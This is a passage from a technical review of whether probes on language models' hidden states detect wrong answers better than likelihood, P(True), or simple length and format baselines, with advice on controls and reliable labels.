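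These models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which are easy to spot. A stronger generator would make fewer such mistakes, and its errors would be harder to detect from length and format. The result also applies less to the short names in Gekhman and colleagues' study, where almost every answer is complete.

A few obvious failures can matter a lot when choosing among a model's answers. Kirin's study tested a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token, and had it give four answers to each logic question. On the 39 test questions with both right and wrong answers, a probe on the hidden states picked a right answer 34 times, compared with an average of 23.0 for random choice. A selector that used only length, the presence of a final-answer line and whether the answer had hit the token limit picked a right answer 35 times. In 26 of the 39 cases,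 every answer with a readable conclusion was right, so avoiding those without one guaranteed a right choice.

Kirin then resampled until each question had four answers with readable conclusions. On the 32 questions that still had both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right answer 27 times, the visible features did so 24 times, and random choice would have averaged 20.7. The probe's lead over the visible features could be due to chance. The hidden states may help once the formatting clues are gone, but showing that would take a larger test.

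### Whether the scorer needs the generator's own states

If a generator's hidden states contained special information about its own mistakes, the generator should predict them better than another model could. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions. Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Qwen is also stronger on these questions, so it more often had the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer.

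Given only the questions, Llama and Qwen predicted whether Llama would answer correctly with similar accuracy (77.6% and 78.2%). But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that a model has no advantage in predicting its own mistakes.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight generators. Its AUROC for Llama3-70B's answers was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). Some of that difference comes from training on graded answers, since P(True) involves no training. Including answers from other generators also helped. On Qwen3-8B's answers, the trained model's AUROC was 0.867 after training on all eight generators and 0.835 after training on Qwen3-8B's answers alone.

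Xiao and colleagues also tested the scorer with parts of its input removed. The scorer can learn from the question alone which topics the generator often gets wrong. Adding the chosen option lets the scorer check that option against its own knowledge, which raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Adding the full response lets it also use the wording and explanation, which raised accuracy further. None of these inputs requires access to the generator's hidden states.

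A model may have information about its own correctness that other models lack, but tests on all questions can miss this because models tend to fail on the same ones. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using hidden states that either it or another model produced from the question alone. On the full test sets, another model's states generally worked about as well, but the two models were both right or both wrong on 75 to 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

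The factual result suggests that a model's hidden states contain some information about whether it can recall a particular fact. However, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model has recalled something, not whether it is true. According to Ashuach and colleagues' summary, these states look the same when a model recalls a false association as when it recalls a true one. If so, a scorer that uses only these states would miss the same kind of confident error that likelihood misses. Catching such an error requires a source that contains the correct fact.

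*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit. Hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best baseline, which was within the noise. They improved predictions of whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up by 7.4 points over a classifier that read the prompt. A model's hidden states have to reflect whether it will refuse because the model itself determines that, while the correctness of an answer depends on facts outside the model.

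### Controls for a claim of extra information

Researchers should rule out simpler explanations before concluding that a trained score contains information that likelihood lacks. The baseline in the held-out test described earlier should account for the answer's length and format, including whether the answer is complete. Otherwise, a probe can appear to add information about correctness when it is only detecting unfinished answers.

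Another test shows why the baseline also needs to include question difficulty. Kirin used the first 48 tokens of the looped model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. A probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, the probe reached 0.683, and token confidence combined with facts about the question, such as its length and the depth of the proof, reached 0.681. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time, so it had picked up more than difficulty. But a simple classifier using only the words of the same text did so 75% of the time.

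The baselines need to include P(True) because it is often the strongest score available from output probabilities. Its results change a lot with the prompt, so researchers should try more than one wording. If the new score is trained, the baseline should be trained on the same labels, so that any gain from hidden states can be separated from the gain from training.

The labels have to be reliable. In Villuri and colleagues' generation test, replacing keyword labels with careful judging cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. The keyword labels had partly measured how an answer looked, so any score that tracked appearance seemed to detect correctness. Exact matching can be just as misleading. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, it would have missed 60 to 81% of the right answers, depending on the type of question, because those answers gave the name in a different form.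 Gekhman and colleagues used a language-model judge instead and checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand.

Few comparisons meet all these conditions. Villuri and colleagues' verification test comes close. It has exact labels, one-word answers, and both a valid and an invalid conclusion for each set of premises, but it leaves out sequence likelihood. Gekhman and colleagues include likelihood and P(True) but no baseline built from the visible text.
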